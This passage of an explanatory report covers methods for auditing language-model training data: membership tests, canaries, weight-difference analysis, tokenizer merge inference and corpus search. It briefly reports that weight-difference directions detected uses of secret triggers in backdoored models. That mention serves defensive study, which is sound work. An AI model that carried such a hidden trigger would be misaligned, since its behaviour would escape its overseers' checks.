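3. Compare each attempt with the real ending, using measures such as the share of the real ending's words that it contains and the longest sequence of words that both have in the same order.
4. Give the closest attempts the highest rewards, and adjust the weights to make similar attempts more likely.
5. Repeat this for 30 steps or more, then have the model write new endings and score how well they match. A good match suggests a member.

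Fine-tuning the model on the real endings would make members harder to distinguish from non-members, because the model would learn the endings of both. With rewards, the model trains only on its own attempts, never directly on the real ending. In one comparison, ADRA's AUC rose as this training continued, while that of ordinary fine-tuning fell.

The rewards still pass on some information about the endings. To limit this, ADRA compares each attempt with eight endings, of which one is real and seven come from other candidates, and rewards the best match with any of them:

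reward = max(s₀, s₁, …, s₇)

Here s₀ is the similarity to the real ending. A second version, ADRA+, first estimates the probability q that the document is a member, using a score such as Min-K%. It then uses

reward = q × max(s₀, s₁, …, s₇) + (1 − q) × max(s₁, …, s₇)

so documents that already look like members get more encouragement towards their real endings.

The table compares ADRA+ with two alternatives that do not change the weights. The first has the original model write the same number of endings and scores them. The second is the best of the probability scores, including the reference score where the team had a reference model.

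| Test set | How non-members differ from members | ADRA+ | Endings from the original model | Best probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (arXiv papers) | Papers from about two years later | 0.924 | 0.815 | 0.711 |
| AIME (competition maths) | Problems from 2025 instead of 2021–2024 | 0.859 | 0.727 | 0.783 |
| BookMIA (novels and other books) | Later books | 0.784 | 0.736 | 0.633 |
| Olympia Math | Random split | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.703 |
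| Tulu 3 (Aya) | Examples the developer left out | 0.665 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| WikiMIA 2024 Hard | Different versions of the same articles | 0.606 | 0.543 | 0.506 |

ADRA+ beat the original model's endings every time, so changing the weights reveals something that sampling misses. But the highest AUCs come from test sets where members and non-members differ in date. In the Dolma 3 test, the members are arXiv papers from April 2023 or earlier, while the non-members date from 2025 or later. A model may be better at completing papers on topics that were common in its training data, even if it didn't train on those particular papers. The AUC of 0.924 may therefore partly reflect the difference in dates.

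The reference score did as well as ADRA+ on Olympia Math, where a random split rules out this problem, and slightly better on the Tulu 3 data. ADRA+ is most useful when no suitable reference model exists, as is usually the case for a base model. The test sets were also small. Every set whose size Yin and colleagues describe in detail had at most 128 documents per run. The main results give only AUCs, which don't show how often ADRA+ would lead to a false accusation against a developer at a threshold strict enough for a court.

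The team also trained a model on answers written by DeepSeek's R1 and tested whether ADRA could distinguish them from answers to the same problems by Google's Gemini. It did so with an AUC of 0.984. This result needs similar caution, because a model trained on R1's answers should also write more like R1 in general. ADRA may therefore have detected R1's style rather than the individual answers.

### The missing false-positive rate

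Zhang and colleagues argue that no test of this kind can prove that a developer used an arbitrary document, however good the score becomes. To convince a judge, the document's owner has to show that the result would be very unlikely if the developer had not used it. Outsiders can't show this because they would need to know how the model would have behaved without the document, and they don't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to retrain the model.

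The strongest tests rely on training other models. Carlini and colleagues developed one that compares the audited model's loss on a document with the losses of many models trained for the comparison. But *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes the more common situation, in which an auditor has one finished model and cannot train others.

The KTH results weaken the argument slightly, because a reference model trained on the same data in a different order was almost as good as the ideal one. An auditor therefore doesn't need to reproduce a training run exactly. But the auditor would still need nearly the same data, and anyone who has the developer's corpus can search it for the document instead.

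Owners have tried easier ways to estimate the false-positive rate, but Zhang and colleagues find flaws in each. If owners compare the document with later ones, they may mistake differences due to date for signs of training. Comparing documents from just before and just after the training data's cutoff date reduces this problem, but if the developer collected that source a year earlier, neither group was in the corpus. Developers also sometimes add newer data without changing the official cutoff date.

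A more ingenious idea is to compare a published text with drafts that the author never released. But the final version is usually better than the drafts, so a model might assign it a higher probability even without training on it. A subtler problem is that other people write about the published version. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the books would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a copy with "Leo Osborne" in it, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the developer had used the books.

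In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests for membership in the training data often flag examples that were not used in training but closely resemble one that was. A developer accused in court could demonstrate this to the judge. They argue that these tests can identify a group of similar examples that the model has memorised, but not which of them the developer used.

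### Random strings as evidence

The solution that Zhang and colleagues favour is to make part of the document random. Imagine that a newspaper hides a random nine-digit number, called a canary, in the code of each article's web page. After a model comes out, an auditor calculates its loss on the real number and on 999 other numbers drawn in the same way. If the developer didn't use the page, the real number is as likely to have any one rank as any other. It therefore has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. In general, if the auditor counts a rank of k or better among N candidates as proof, then

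false-positive rate ≤ k / N

This holds for any model, and the auditor doesn't need to know anything about the training data. It only requires that the number was chosen at random and that the choice didn't affect anything else in the corpus. If another site copied the page along with the hidden number, the test would still show that the developer had used some copy, but not that the copy came from the newspaper.

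To watermark a text, its owner secretly divides the vocabulary into two lists at random and uses slightly more words from one of them throughout. A model trained on enough such text picks up the same preference, which an auditor can measure. According to Zhang and colleagues, this can work even if only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. They also accept a long, distinctive passage extracted from the model as proof, since the model is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

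Canaries and watermarks can help audit an existing model only if the owner added them before the developer collected the data. A crawler might also filter out meaningless strings. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) avoid these problems by using random strings that are already in the data. Programmers often post hashes, which are strings of letters and digits that a standard formula calculates from a file. Shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses are similar. An auditor can generate any number of fake strings in the same format.

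To test whether a developer used a collection, Rossi and colleagues took 100 such identifiers from it and generated 127 fakes for each. They combined several membership scores to rank each real identifier among its fakes. If the developer didn't use the collection, the ranks should be spread evenly from 1 to 128. They measured how uneven the ranks were with a standard statistical test, and counted a result as positive if chance would produce it less than 1% of the time.

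They tried this on four models with public training data. All 31 tests on data the models had trained on were positive, and all seven on unused data were negative. Individual identifiers were far harder to detect. For one of the models, Pythia 12B, the best single score had an average AUC of about 0.60. The KTH study found the same contrast between one document and a collection, but this method needs neither a reference model nor similar documents that the developer didn't use.

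But the fakes must match the format of the real identifiers exactly. When the team generated them with the wrong mixture of capital and small letters, the test also flagged data that the models had not trained on. A hash can also appear on many sites, for example if it identifies a popular program, so an auditor should prefer identifiers that occur nowhere else. Many collections contain few such identifiers. For a set of maths problems without any, the researchers changed the numbers in each problem, recalculated the answer and used the altered versions as the fakes. It is harder to see how an auditor could alter a novel or a patient's letter without making the fakes recognisable.

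## What do weights reveal about the make-up of the training data?

A fine-tuned model's weights can roughly show what kinds of text it was fine-tuned on, and in what proportions, if an auditor also has the base model. For the base model's training data, the best clues about proportions come from the tokenizer, a file that developers usually release with the weights. These clues may describe a different dataset from the one used to train the model.

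### Which texts would push the weights this way?

An auditor who has both the base model and the fine-tuned model can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to find the direction in which fine-tuning moved them. The auditor can also use the gradient to calculate the direction in which training on any given text would push the weights. Texts like those the developer used should tend to push the weights in the direction they actually moved.

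Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning raised the first by 3 and the second by 1. The auditor has three candidate texts and calculates the training step each would cause. To score a text, the auditor multiplies its step by the actual change for each weight, then adds the results.

| Candidate | Training step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | (1, 0) | 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3 |
| Text B | (0, 1) | 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1 |
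| Text C | (−1, 1) | −1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = −2 |

Text A looks most like the training data and text C least, but we can't tell from the scores which texts the developer used. If each text always causes the same step, the steps from three copies of A and one of B add up to (3, 1), and so do the steps from four copies of A and one of C. Text C could therefore have been in the training data despite its negative score. In a real model with billions of weights, two combinations of texts are less likely to give exactly the same total, but there are also far more texts to combine.

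### Substitutes for the real data

Morris, Yin and colleagues turned this idea into a method called SELECT in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025). In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million weights, on 10,000 examples from AG News, a dataset of news stories in four categories. They then searched a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages for text that could replace those examples.

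1. The fine-tuned model assigns one of the four news categories to each passage. This supplies the "right answer" that the gradient calculation needs.
2. SELECT blends the base and fine-tuned weights in several proportions, as stand-ins for the stages of training that the auditor can't see.
3. For each passage and each blend, it calculates the gradient for the last layer only, and compresses it to 4,096 numbers in a way that roughly preserves the scores.
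4. It picks 1,000 passages one at a time, aiming for a set whose training steps, added together, point in the direction of the change in the weights.
5. The researchers train a fresh copy of the base model on those passages and test it on real news stories.

The score for a single text x is

score(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the base weights, θ_f for the fine-tuned weights, and ∇ℓ(x; θ₀) for the gradient on x at the base weights. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the minus sign. Taken literally, it would favour texts that push the weights the wrong way, because a training step goes against the gradient. The paper's explanation in words has the direction right.

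Choosing passages that work together matters because the highest-scoring ones tend to be alike. In the two-weight example, an auditor who took only top scorers would take copies of text A, and their total would never point towards (3, 1). In the real test, a model trained on the 1,000 highest-scoring passages got 48.0% of news stories right, while one trained on 1,000 random passages got 65.6%. A model trained on SELECT's passages got 80.1%, and the model trained on the real data got 88.3%.

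Some of this success comes from the labels. The fine-tuned model also labelled the random passages, and these were enough to reach 65.6%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But the further rise to 80.1% comes from the choice of passages, so the change in the weights contains usable information about what the model learned from its training data.

The passages SELECT chose were not much like the original texts, which weren't in the pool. Morris and colleagues converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning, and measured the distance between the selected set and the real one. The distance was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for SELECT's. It fell to 0.685 when they replaced all the selected passages with real training examples, so SELECT closed only about a tenth of the gap. A simpler method, which chose passages by how predictable they were, got slightly closer to the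 real texts (1.06), but the model trained on its choices was only 63.0% accurate. Evidently, a passage doesn't have to resemble a news story to be a good substitute for one in training.

The same thing happened with Llama 3.2 3B, which the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary documents instead of labelled examples. SELECT reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of error, from 3.3 with random documents to 2.3, close to the 2.0 achieved with the real data. But the distance to the real documents stayed at 1.33.

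The pool also has to be suitable. When the researchers used film reviews as the pool for the news task, accuracy was only 36%. Accuracy and distance both improved as real training examples made up a larger share of the pool. SELECT may therefore be more useful to an auditor who already suspects that the developer used part of some public dataset.

### Estimating the shares

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, July 2026) uses the same geometry to estimate the proportion of each category in the training data. The method assumes that the auditor knows which categories the data might contain and has some labelled examples of each.

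1. WARP blends the base and fine-tuned weights at 15 evenly spaced points.
2. At each point, it scores 2,500 sample texts by how strongly their training steps point towards the fine-tuned weights:

   m = −g · v / |v|

Here g is the gradient for the text, v is the change still needed to reach the fine-tuned weights, and |v| is the length of v. The formula includes the minus sign. The method then rescales the scores at each point to run from 0 to 1, averages them within each category, and converts the averages into shares.

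The simple version of step 4 averages each category's scores over all 15 points, which gives one number m_k for category k, and then calculates

share of category k = e^(m_k/τ) / (sum of e^(m/τ) over all categories)

τ controls how strongly differences in scores affect the estimated shares. If three categories average 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, their estimated shares are 67%, 24% and 9% when τ is 0.1, but 37%, 33% and 30% when τ is 1. The scores determine the order of the categories, but the percentages also depend on τ, which the auditor has to choose. A second version avoids this choice by training a small network on models with known mixtures to convert scores into shares.

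Huang and colleagues tested both versions on BERT and GPT-2 small, two early language models. They used four datasets and treated the labels in each, such as news topics or review ratings, as the categories. For each dataset, they fine-tuned each model on 40 mixtures of 5,000 examples. The table gives each version's average error in the estimated shares, in percentage points, with its best way of blending the weights.

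| Method | BERT | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Assume equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Membership inference | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP, simple version | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| WARP, trained version | 4.6 | 10.4 |

The membership inference test measures how much fine-tuning lowered the model's error on each sample text, decides which texts look like training data, and counts them by category. According to the paper's text, the simple version of WARP beats every alternative, but the paper's table shows that the test did better on all four datasets with BERT. Even the trained version of WARP beat the test on only two of them. The comparison may be slightly unfair to WARP, because the researchers chose the threshold that made the test most accurate, and a real auditor wouldn't know which threshold that was.

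On GPT-2, which is closer in design to modern chatbots, WARP did better than the alternatives but was still inaccurate. With the four news categories, the trained version was off by 11.5 percentage points on average. At that error, a category that made up 40% of the training data might be estimated at about 28% or 52%.

The trained version worked better with blended weights than with copies of the model saved during training, with an error on BERT of 4.6 points instead of 7.4. Huang and colleagues suggest that real training takes a noisy path, which blending smooths out. Not needing the saved copies helps outside auditors, who seldom have them.

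The trained version requires a lot of preparation. For each dataset and model, it learned from 32 other models that the researchers had fine-tuned on known mixtures. Both versions had sample texts from the same source as the training data, so the tests don't show how well they work when an auditor has to guess the source.

### Reading the change itself

SELECT and WARP can only evaluate candidates that the auditor supplies. Other methods examine the difference between the two models directly, which could reveal a subject the auditor hadn't thought of.

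Turning a base model into a chat model changes nearly all of its weights, so looking for the ones that changed doesn't help. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and found that only two of the 339 tables of weights were identical. For Llama 3.1 8B, none of the 291 were. The size of the change ranged from 0.6% for one Mistral model to between 11% and 16% for the Llama 3.2 series. It might reflect how heavily each developer trained the chat version, but the models also differ in architecture and data, so size alone is weak evidence about the training.

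Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for the main directions of the change instead. They write the change in each table of weights, ΔW, as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

As in parameter decomposition, each part reads one direction (v) and writes to another (u), and σ measures how much the part contributes. But this standard calculation needs no training and lists the largest parts first. The researchers kept the top 20 directions from each of two tables per layer and ran a million chat transcripts through the model. For each direction, they found the ten transcripts that matched it most and the ten that matched it least, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what each group had in common.

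They did this for the chat versions of three open-weight models. One of these, OLMo 7B, has public fine-tuning data, so they could also check how much of that data concerned each subject. The table shows how many directions have a summary that mentions each subject, out of 1,000 or more for each model. The last column shows the subject's share of a sample from each of OLMo's two fine-tuning datasets.

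| Subject | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B | Share of OLMo's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 26 | 2 | 1 | 0.1% in both |
| Poetry | 12 | 33 | 3 | 1.0% and 1.3% |
| Maths or formulas | 23 | 64 | 15 | 4.8% to 7.7% |
| Politics | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.7% to 3.7% |
| Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.1% in both |

Other evidence supports some of these findings. Qwen used emoji in half of its replies to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The Midjourney prompts were a surprising finding, but OLMo's data did contain a few. However, the number of directions related to a subject is a poor guide to its share of the data. Politics made up at least 17 times as much of OLMo's data as Midjourney prompts did, yet it produced no directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data may be present without changing how a model behaves. This is plausible,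 since more examples would change little in a model that already discusses politics as its developer wants. It also means that the method detects what fine-tuning changed, so an auditor who treats the results as a list of the data's contents will miss some of the largest subjects.

The method can also reveal what a developer tried to remove from a model. Researchers had trained one model to forget Harry Potter, and many of the transcripts that stood out were about Harry Potter. In tests on models with backdoors, the directions flagged at least 93% of uses of the secret trigger in eight of nine set-ups, and two-thirds in the ninth. But the method can't detect a subject or trigger that appears in none of the transcripts.

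### Asking the model what it learned

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe its own fine-tuning. They first made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of the same model, each of which brought up a particular topic, such as the NBA, only when the user's message began with a particular code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that a version with the adapter added would name its topic when asked.

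On 100 versions that the adapter had not trained on, Qwen3 4B's answers averaged 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the models were asked without the adapter, their answers scored 1.21. The adapter didn't need the secret code, so in this case the weights revealed something that ordinary questions almost never did.

The adapter performed much worse outside the task it was trained for. A second adapter learned to summarise the news event that a model had been fine-tuned on, and scored 4.22. When Goel and colleagues swapped the two adapters, the scores fell to 1.25 and 1.22, about the same as simply asking the model. They also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic. These failed on all 100 test versions of each of five models, even though there were only 1,000 possible codes. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect wouldn't know which adapter to train.

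### Traces that fade in realistic training

A simpler approach is to run both models on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of a base model and a fine-tuned model on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the differences. They translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions. With the difference added, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking began to write about a method for baking cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

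The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what 33 models had been trained on. The agent could ask each model up to five questions, and it identified the broad subject of the training data for 91% of them. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the activations identified the subject for 39%.

This success depends on how researchers make the test models. Every example in the fine-tuning data concerned the same subject, so the models learned a slight bias toward it that was present whatever the input. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of related and unrelated text, the agent's average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues conclude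 that narrowly fine-tuned models are a poor substitute for real ones in research of this kind, which is also a reason to be cautious about the high scores in the previous experiment.

A newer method copes better with mixed data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two models give to each possible next token, before the inference code converts those scores into probabilities:

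Δ = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the base model

At each position in a collection of web texts, the method lists the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts which tokens appear most often across the lists. A model fine-tuned on baking gives "cake" a higher score even where the word would be out of place. The increase may be far too small to affect what the model writes, but the count combines thousands of small increases. The method found more relevant tokens than the earlier method at every level of dilution, up to two unrelated texts for each fine-tuning text. It requires the full list of scores from both models, but not their activations.

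Kocher and colleagues can also group tokens that tend to rise together. For a model fine-tuned on both baking and computer code, one group concerned cakes and another programming. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the artificial training documents, so the method detected the documents' format as well as their subjects. On models with many hidden biases, a single run found words related to about a third of them. That would give an auditor a useful start, but they would need other methods to find the rest.

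### Odd tokens in gpt-oss

All these methods need a base model for comparison, but OpenAI didn't release one with gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the training data in a few lines, as trillions of tokens of text "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge", with harmful content filtered out. In September 2025, an outside researcher showed that the weights reveal a little more about the data.

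A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The length of an embedding is

length = √(x₁² + x₂² + … )

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers in the list. Training changes a token's embedding when the token appears in the data, and many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. A token that never appears should therefore end up with a very short embedding. In gpt-oss, 936 tokens had lengths of around 2. They included tokens that OpenAI had reserved for future use and pieces of characters that never occur in valid text.

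Common words such as "code" and "accordingly" were at the other end, with lengths above 200. But many strange tokens also had lengths of around 200, including Abkhaz words and phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. The researcher took about 50 of the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-5, to translate each one four times. GPT-5's weights are secret, but it uses the same vocabulary. The larger gpt-oss model translated ten of the phrases correctly every time, including one that means roughly "watch explicit videos for free", and got 26 wrong every time. Claude 4, which served as a check, translated them all.

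This evidence concerns both the sample of text used to build the tokenizer and the data used to train the model. A phrase gets its own token if it is common in the tokenizer's sample, so a token for a gambling slogan is evidence about that sample. OpenAI states that the gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one it made for GPT-4o, so the slogan may never have been in the training data for gpt-oss. The translations are evidence about that training data. A model receives such a phrase as a single token, without its characters, so it can hardly translate the phrase unless the token appeared in training. The ten phrases gpt-oss always translated were almost certainly in its training data, and the 26 failures suggest that many of the others were rare or absent.

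The embedding lengths are weaker evidence. They were useful for choosing which tokens to test, but nobody has explained why unfamiliar phrases have such long embeddings when weight decay should have shrunk them. Many things other than a token's frequency can affect the length. OpenAI's figures show that the model uses separate embedding tables for reading and writing tokens, which makes the lengths easier to interpret than if it used one table for both. A single table for the vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, with 2,880 numbers each, would hold 579 million numbers, and the model card lists twice that many.

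The translations also don't show where the phrases came from. Models were more likely to recognise phrases that appeared more often on GitHub, with a correlation of 0.45. GitHub is a site for sharing code, where some people post spam and others post lists of words to block. But phrases common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere too. A developer that carefully excluded adult websites could still have collected the phrases from a list of banned words. The test can show that a filter let certain phrases through, but not how much such text there was.

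### What the order of merge rules reveals

The tokenizer's data is worth studying because a developer normally wants it to resemble the model's training data. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate the make-up of the tokenizer's data quite precisely. Even companies that keep their weights secret often publish the tokenizer so that customers can estimate what a request will cost.

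Most tokenizers come from a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the data, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times, recounting the pairs after each merge. The tokenizer file lists the merges in order, so each entry is the pair that was most common at that stage.

Suppose the data contains only English and computer code, and the auditor has samples of both. The table shows how often three pairs occur per 1,000 pairs in each sample.

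| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 5 |
| Semicolon and new line | 0 | 25 |
| Opening and closing bracket | 0 | 15 |

Let a be the share of code. If the first merge is the semicolon and new line, that pair must be at least as common as "th" in the mixture:

25a ≥ 30(1 − a) + 5a, so a ≥ 0.6

If the second merge is "th", that pair must be at least as common as the brackets:

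30(1 − a) + 5a ≥ 15a, so a ≤ 0.75

Two merges have narrowed the share of code to between 60% and 75%. A real tokenizer provides thousands of merges. Each one joined the most common pair at that step, which gives an inequality for every other possible pair. The auditor's samples never match the original data exactly, so some of these inequalities will conflict. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds the shares that violate them least.

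In tests on tokenizers with known training data, the estimated shares of ten languages were typically within 0.02 percentage points of the truth. Different kinds of English, such as books and web pages, are harder to separate because they use mostly the same words, and the typical error was about 1.3 points. Poorly matched samples also make the estimates worse. When Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia to represent languages whose training text came from the wider web, the error for languages rose more than a hundredfold, to about 1.7 points, which would still be accurate enough for most auditing purposes.

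The method suggests that GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on data that was 99% English, GPT-3.5's on data that was 63% code, and GPT-4o's on data that was 39% in languages other than English. Anthropic's tokenizer for the first two generations of Claude appears to have been trained on data that was 58% code and less than 4% non-English text. Such figures could help an auditor see which languages a developer neglected.

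A tokenizer's merges are a less certain guide to the model's training data than to the tokenizer's own. Meta disclosed that the training data for its first Llama model was 4.5% books and 82% general web text. The method estimates that the tokenizer's data was 23% books and 11% web text, so an auditor who took that as the model's mix would have overestimated the share of books about fivefold. The difference is much larger than the method's errors in tests, and Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mix, with more books. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's consists of GPT-3.5's 100,000 merges plus 27,744 new ones, so most of it reflects choices that OpenAI made.

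### Models trained from scratch

None of these methods can recover the mix of data behind a large base model. SELECT, WARP and the methods that read weight differences all need an earlier version of the model. For a base model, that is the set of random weights it had before training, which developers seldom publish. Having those weights might not help much, because a text's effect on the weights changes as training goes on. After trillions of tokens, the direction of the overall change may reveal little about any one kind of text. Zhong and Raghunathan tried to detect backdoors from a fine-tuned model's weights without subtracting the base model's. Their results ranged from perfect to hardly better than guessing, depending on the model.

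Even for fine-tuning, the tests of how well a method recovers data or proportions used small models with a single, short stage of training. Commercial chat models go through several stages with different goals, and Huang and colleagues say they don't know whether blending the first and last weights still approximates such a path reasonably well.

A model's weights are too small to hold the full text of its corpus, but they have room for the shares of a hundred languages and subjects, which would fit in a few hundred bytes. The weights may well determine those shares quite closely, and a future method might recover them. For now, an auditor who wants to know a base model's training mix has to rely on the tokenizer, tests for particular collections, or the developer's disclosures.

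## What does the training corpus show that the weights do not?

An auditor who has the training corpus can use a search engine to check in a fraction of a second whether a sentence occurs anywhere in trillions of tokens. By contrast, the best membership test in the KTH rerun of OLMo 2 missed about two-thirds of the documents it was meant to detect. The corpus is much less useful for predicting how a model will behave, which is one of the main things programmers use source code for.

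Few developers publish their training corpus. Ai2 publishes the corpus for its OLMo models, along with the training code and copies of the weights saved during training. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the AI critic Gary Marcus lists questions that outsiders can't answer about other models: how far the data favours white men, whether it contains instructions relevant to bioweapons, how much of it is under copyright, and whether it includes the answers to tests used to compare models.

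### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading a whole corpus for every query would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine that avoids this by sorting the corpus in advance. If the corpus were "the cat saw the dog", the engine would list every starting position, in alphabetical order of the text that begins there:

| Place in the list | Starting position | Text from there on |
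|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | cat saw the dog |
| 2 | 5 | dog |
| 3 | 3 | saw the dog |
| 4 | 1 | the cat saw the dog |
| 5 | 4 | the dog |

Computer scientists call the middle column a suffix array. It puts all copies of a phrase next to each other. In this example, "the" occupies places 4 and 5, so it occurs twice. To find a phrase, the engine looks at the middle of the list, decides which half the phrase belongs in, and repeats the process on that half. Searching a list of 5 trillion entries takes only about 43 comparisons.

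The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the list. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, that is about 10 terabytes, and building it took two days on one large machine. Counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this index to trace a model's answers to its training data. It covers all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2 32B, including the data for chat training.

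1. Starting from each token in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage that occurs word for word in the corpus. One lookup per starting point is enough. If the corpus doesn't contain the rest of the answer, the lookup ends where that text would belong in the sorted list, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest opening with it.
2. It drops passages that lie inside longer ones, and doesn't let a passage run past the end of a sentence or line.
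3. It keeps the passages that are longest and contain the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer.

OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds to match an average answer against the training data. In one example, OLMo solved a competition maths problem, and OLMoTrace found a line of its working, word for word, in the chat-training data. The model may have memorised that line, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the model can do the calculation itself.

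A match proves that the words are in the corpus, but not that the model learned them from that document. The same words may occur in many others, and a model can also put together a common phrase by itself. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence that it is true. Another approach, influence functions, uses gradients to estimate how much each training example affected an answer, but the calculations require far too much computation for trillions of tokens.

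An unsuccessful search can also mislead, because exact matching misses edited text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each renamed variable breaks a long match into short pieces that many other programs share. An auditor should therefore search for distinctive fragments that nobody would have a reason to change.

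### Where the text came from, and what is missing

Most web documents in OLMo's corpus come with their addresses, so an auditor can find the site and ask whether its owner gave permission. But the address identifies only the site the crawler copied the text from, and someone other than the site's owner may have written it.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million of the Chinese CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news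 site, so an auditor who checked only web addresses would have missed most of them.

Because the training data of commercial models is secret, Waight and colleagues had to use extraction instead. They gave the models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases. This suggests that the models had trained on such text but does not show how much of it there was.

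A published corpus is usually what remains after filtering. To learn what the developer removed, an auditor also needs the filtering code and, ideally, the unfiltered pages. If a corpus contains few texts by women, for example, an auditor can't tell from the corpus alone whether the original web pages contained few or a filter removed them.

Publishing a corpus also has risks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make personal information and copyrighted text easier to find. A commenter on Marcus's essay suggests that companies keep their data secret because disclosing it would expose them to lawsuits.

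### Tracing a bias to the data

The Open Source Initiative argues that without the training code or copies of the model saved during training, auditors will struggle to find out when and where a bias entered it. Researchers have used the OLMo models to look for the sources of several biases, with mixed results.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the first OLMo 7B with its corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they took a sample of 100,000 documents and counted words such as "she" and "him" in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words. The researchers then had three versions of the model write more than 3 million texts about the same occupations, and measured how far each occupation was from an even split:

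score = |share of women − 0.5|

The average was 0.25 for the corpus, equivalent to a split of 75 to 25, and 0.35 for the base model, equivalent to 85 to 15. So the base model amplified the imbalance in its data.

After chat training, the model no longer followed the corpus, and the final version wrote about women more often than men in most occupations. Counting gendered words in the chat-training data would not have predicted this. In the example answers for the first stage, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. The second stage used pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Both sets favoured men, but the imbalance was larger in the rejected answers (20.4% against 12.8%). This kind of training pushes a model towards the accepted answers and away from the rejected ones, so it could still have increased the share of women. Part of the change may also come from the prompts, because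 the base model completed sentences while the chat versions answered questions.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in the newer OLMo 3 7B but couldn't trace it to the data. They asked the model for stories about a person with a given occupation and level of education, and had another model identify the character's gender. They collected 9,600 stories about 15 occupations from the base model and from copies saved after each of three stages of chat training.

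The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage and 3.14 times after the last. If the base model had written about women half the time, the model would have done so 70% of the time after the first stage and 76% after the last. The estimates for the three stages overlap, so only the rise above the base model is certain. The first stage's data contains only 7.7% more female words than male ones, a split of about 52 to 48, and most of its mentions of the 15 occupations concern men.

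Gadhia and colleagues could date the change because they had the copies from each stage, but their word counts didn't explain it. The counts may be too crude. The dataset has about 2.1 million examples, so a small number of stories with female characters could have taught the model how to write stories without affecting the totals much.

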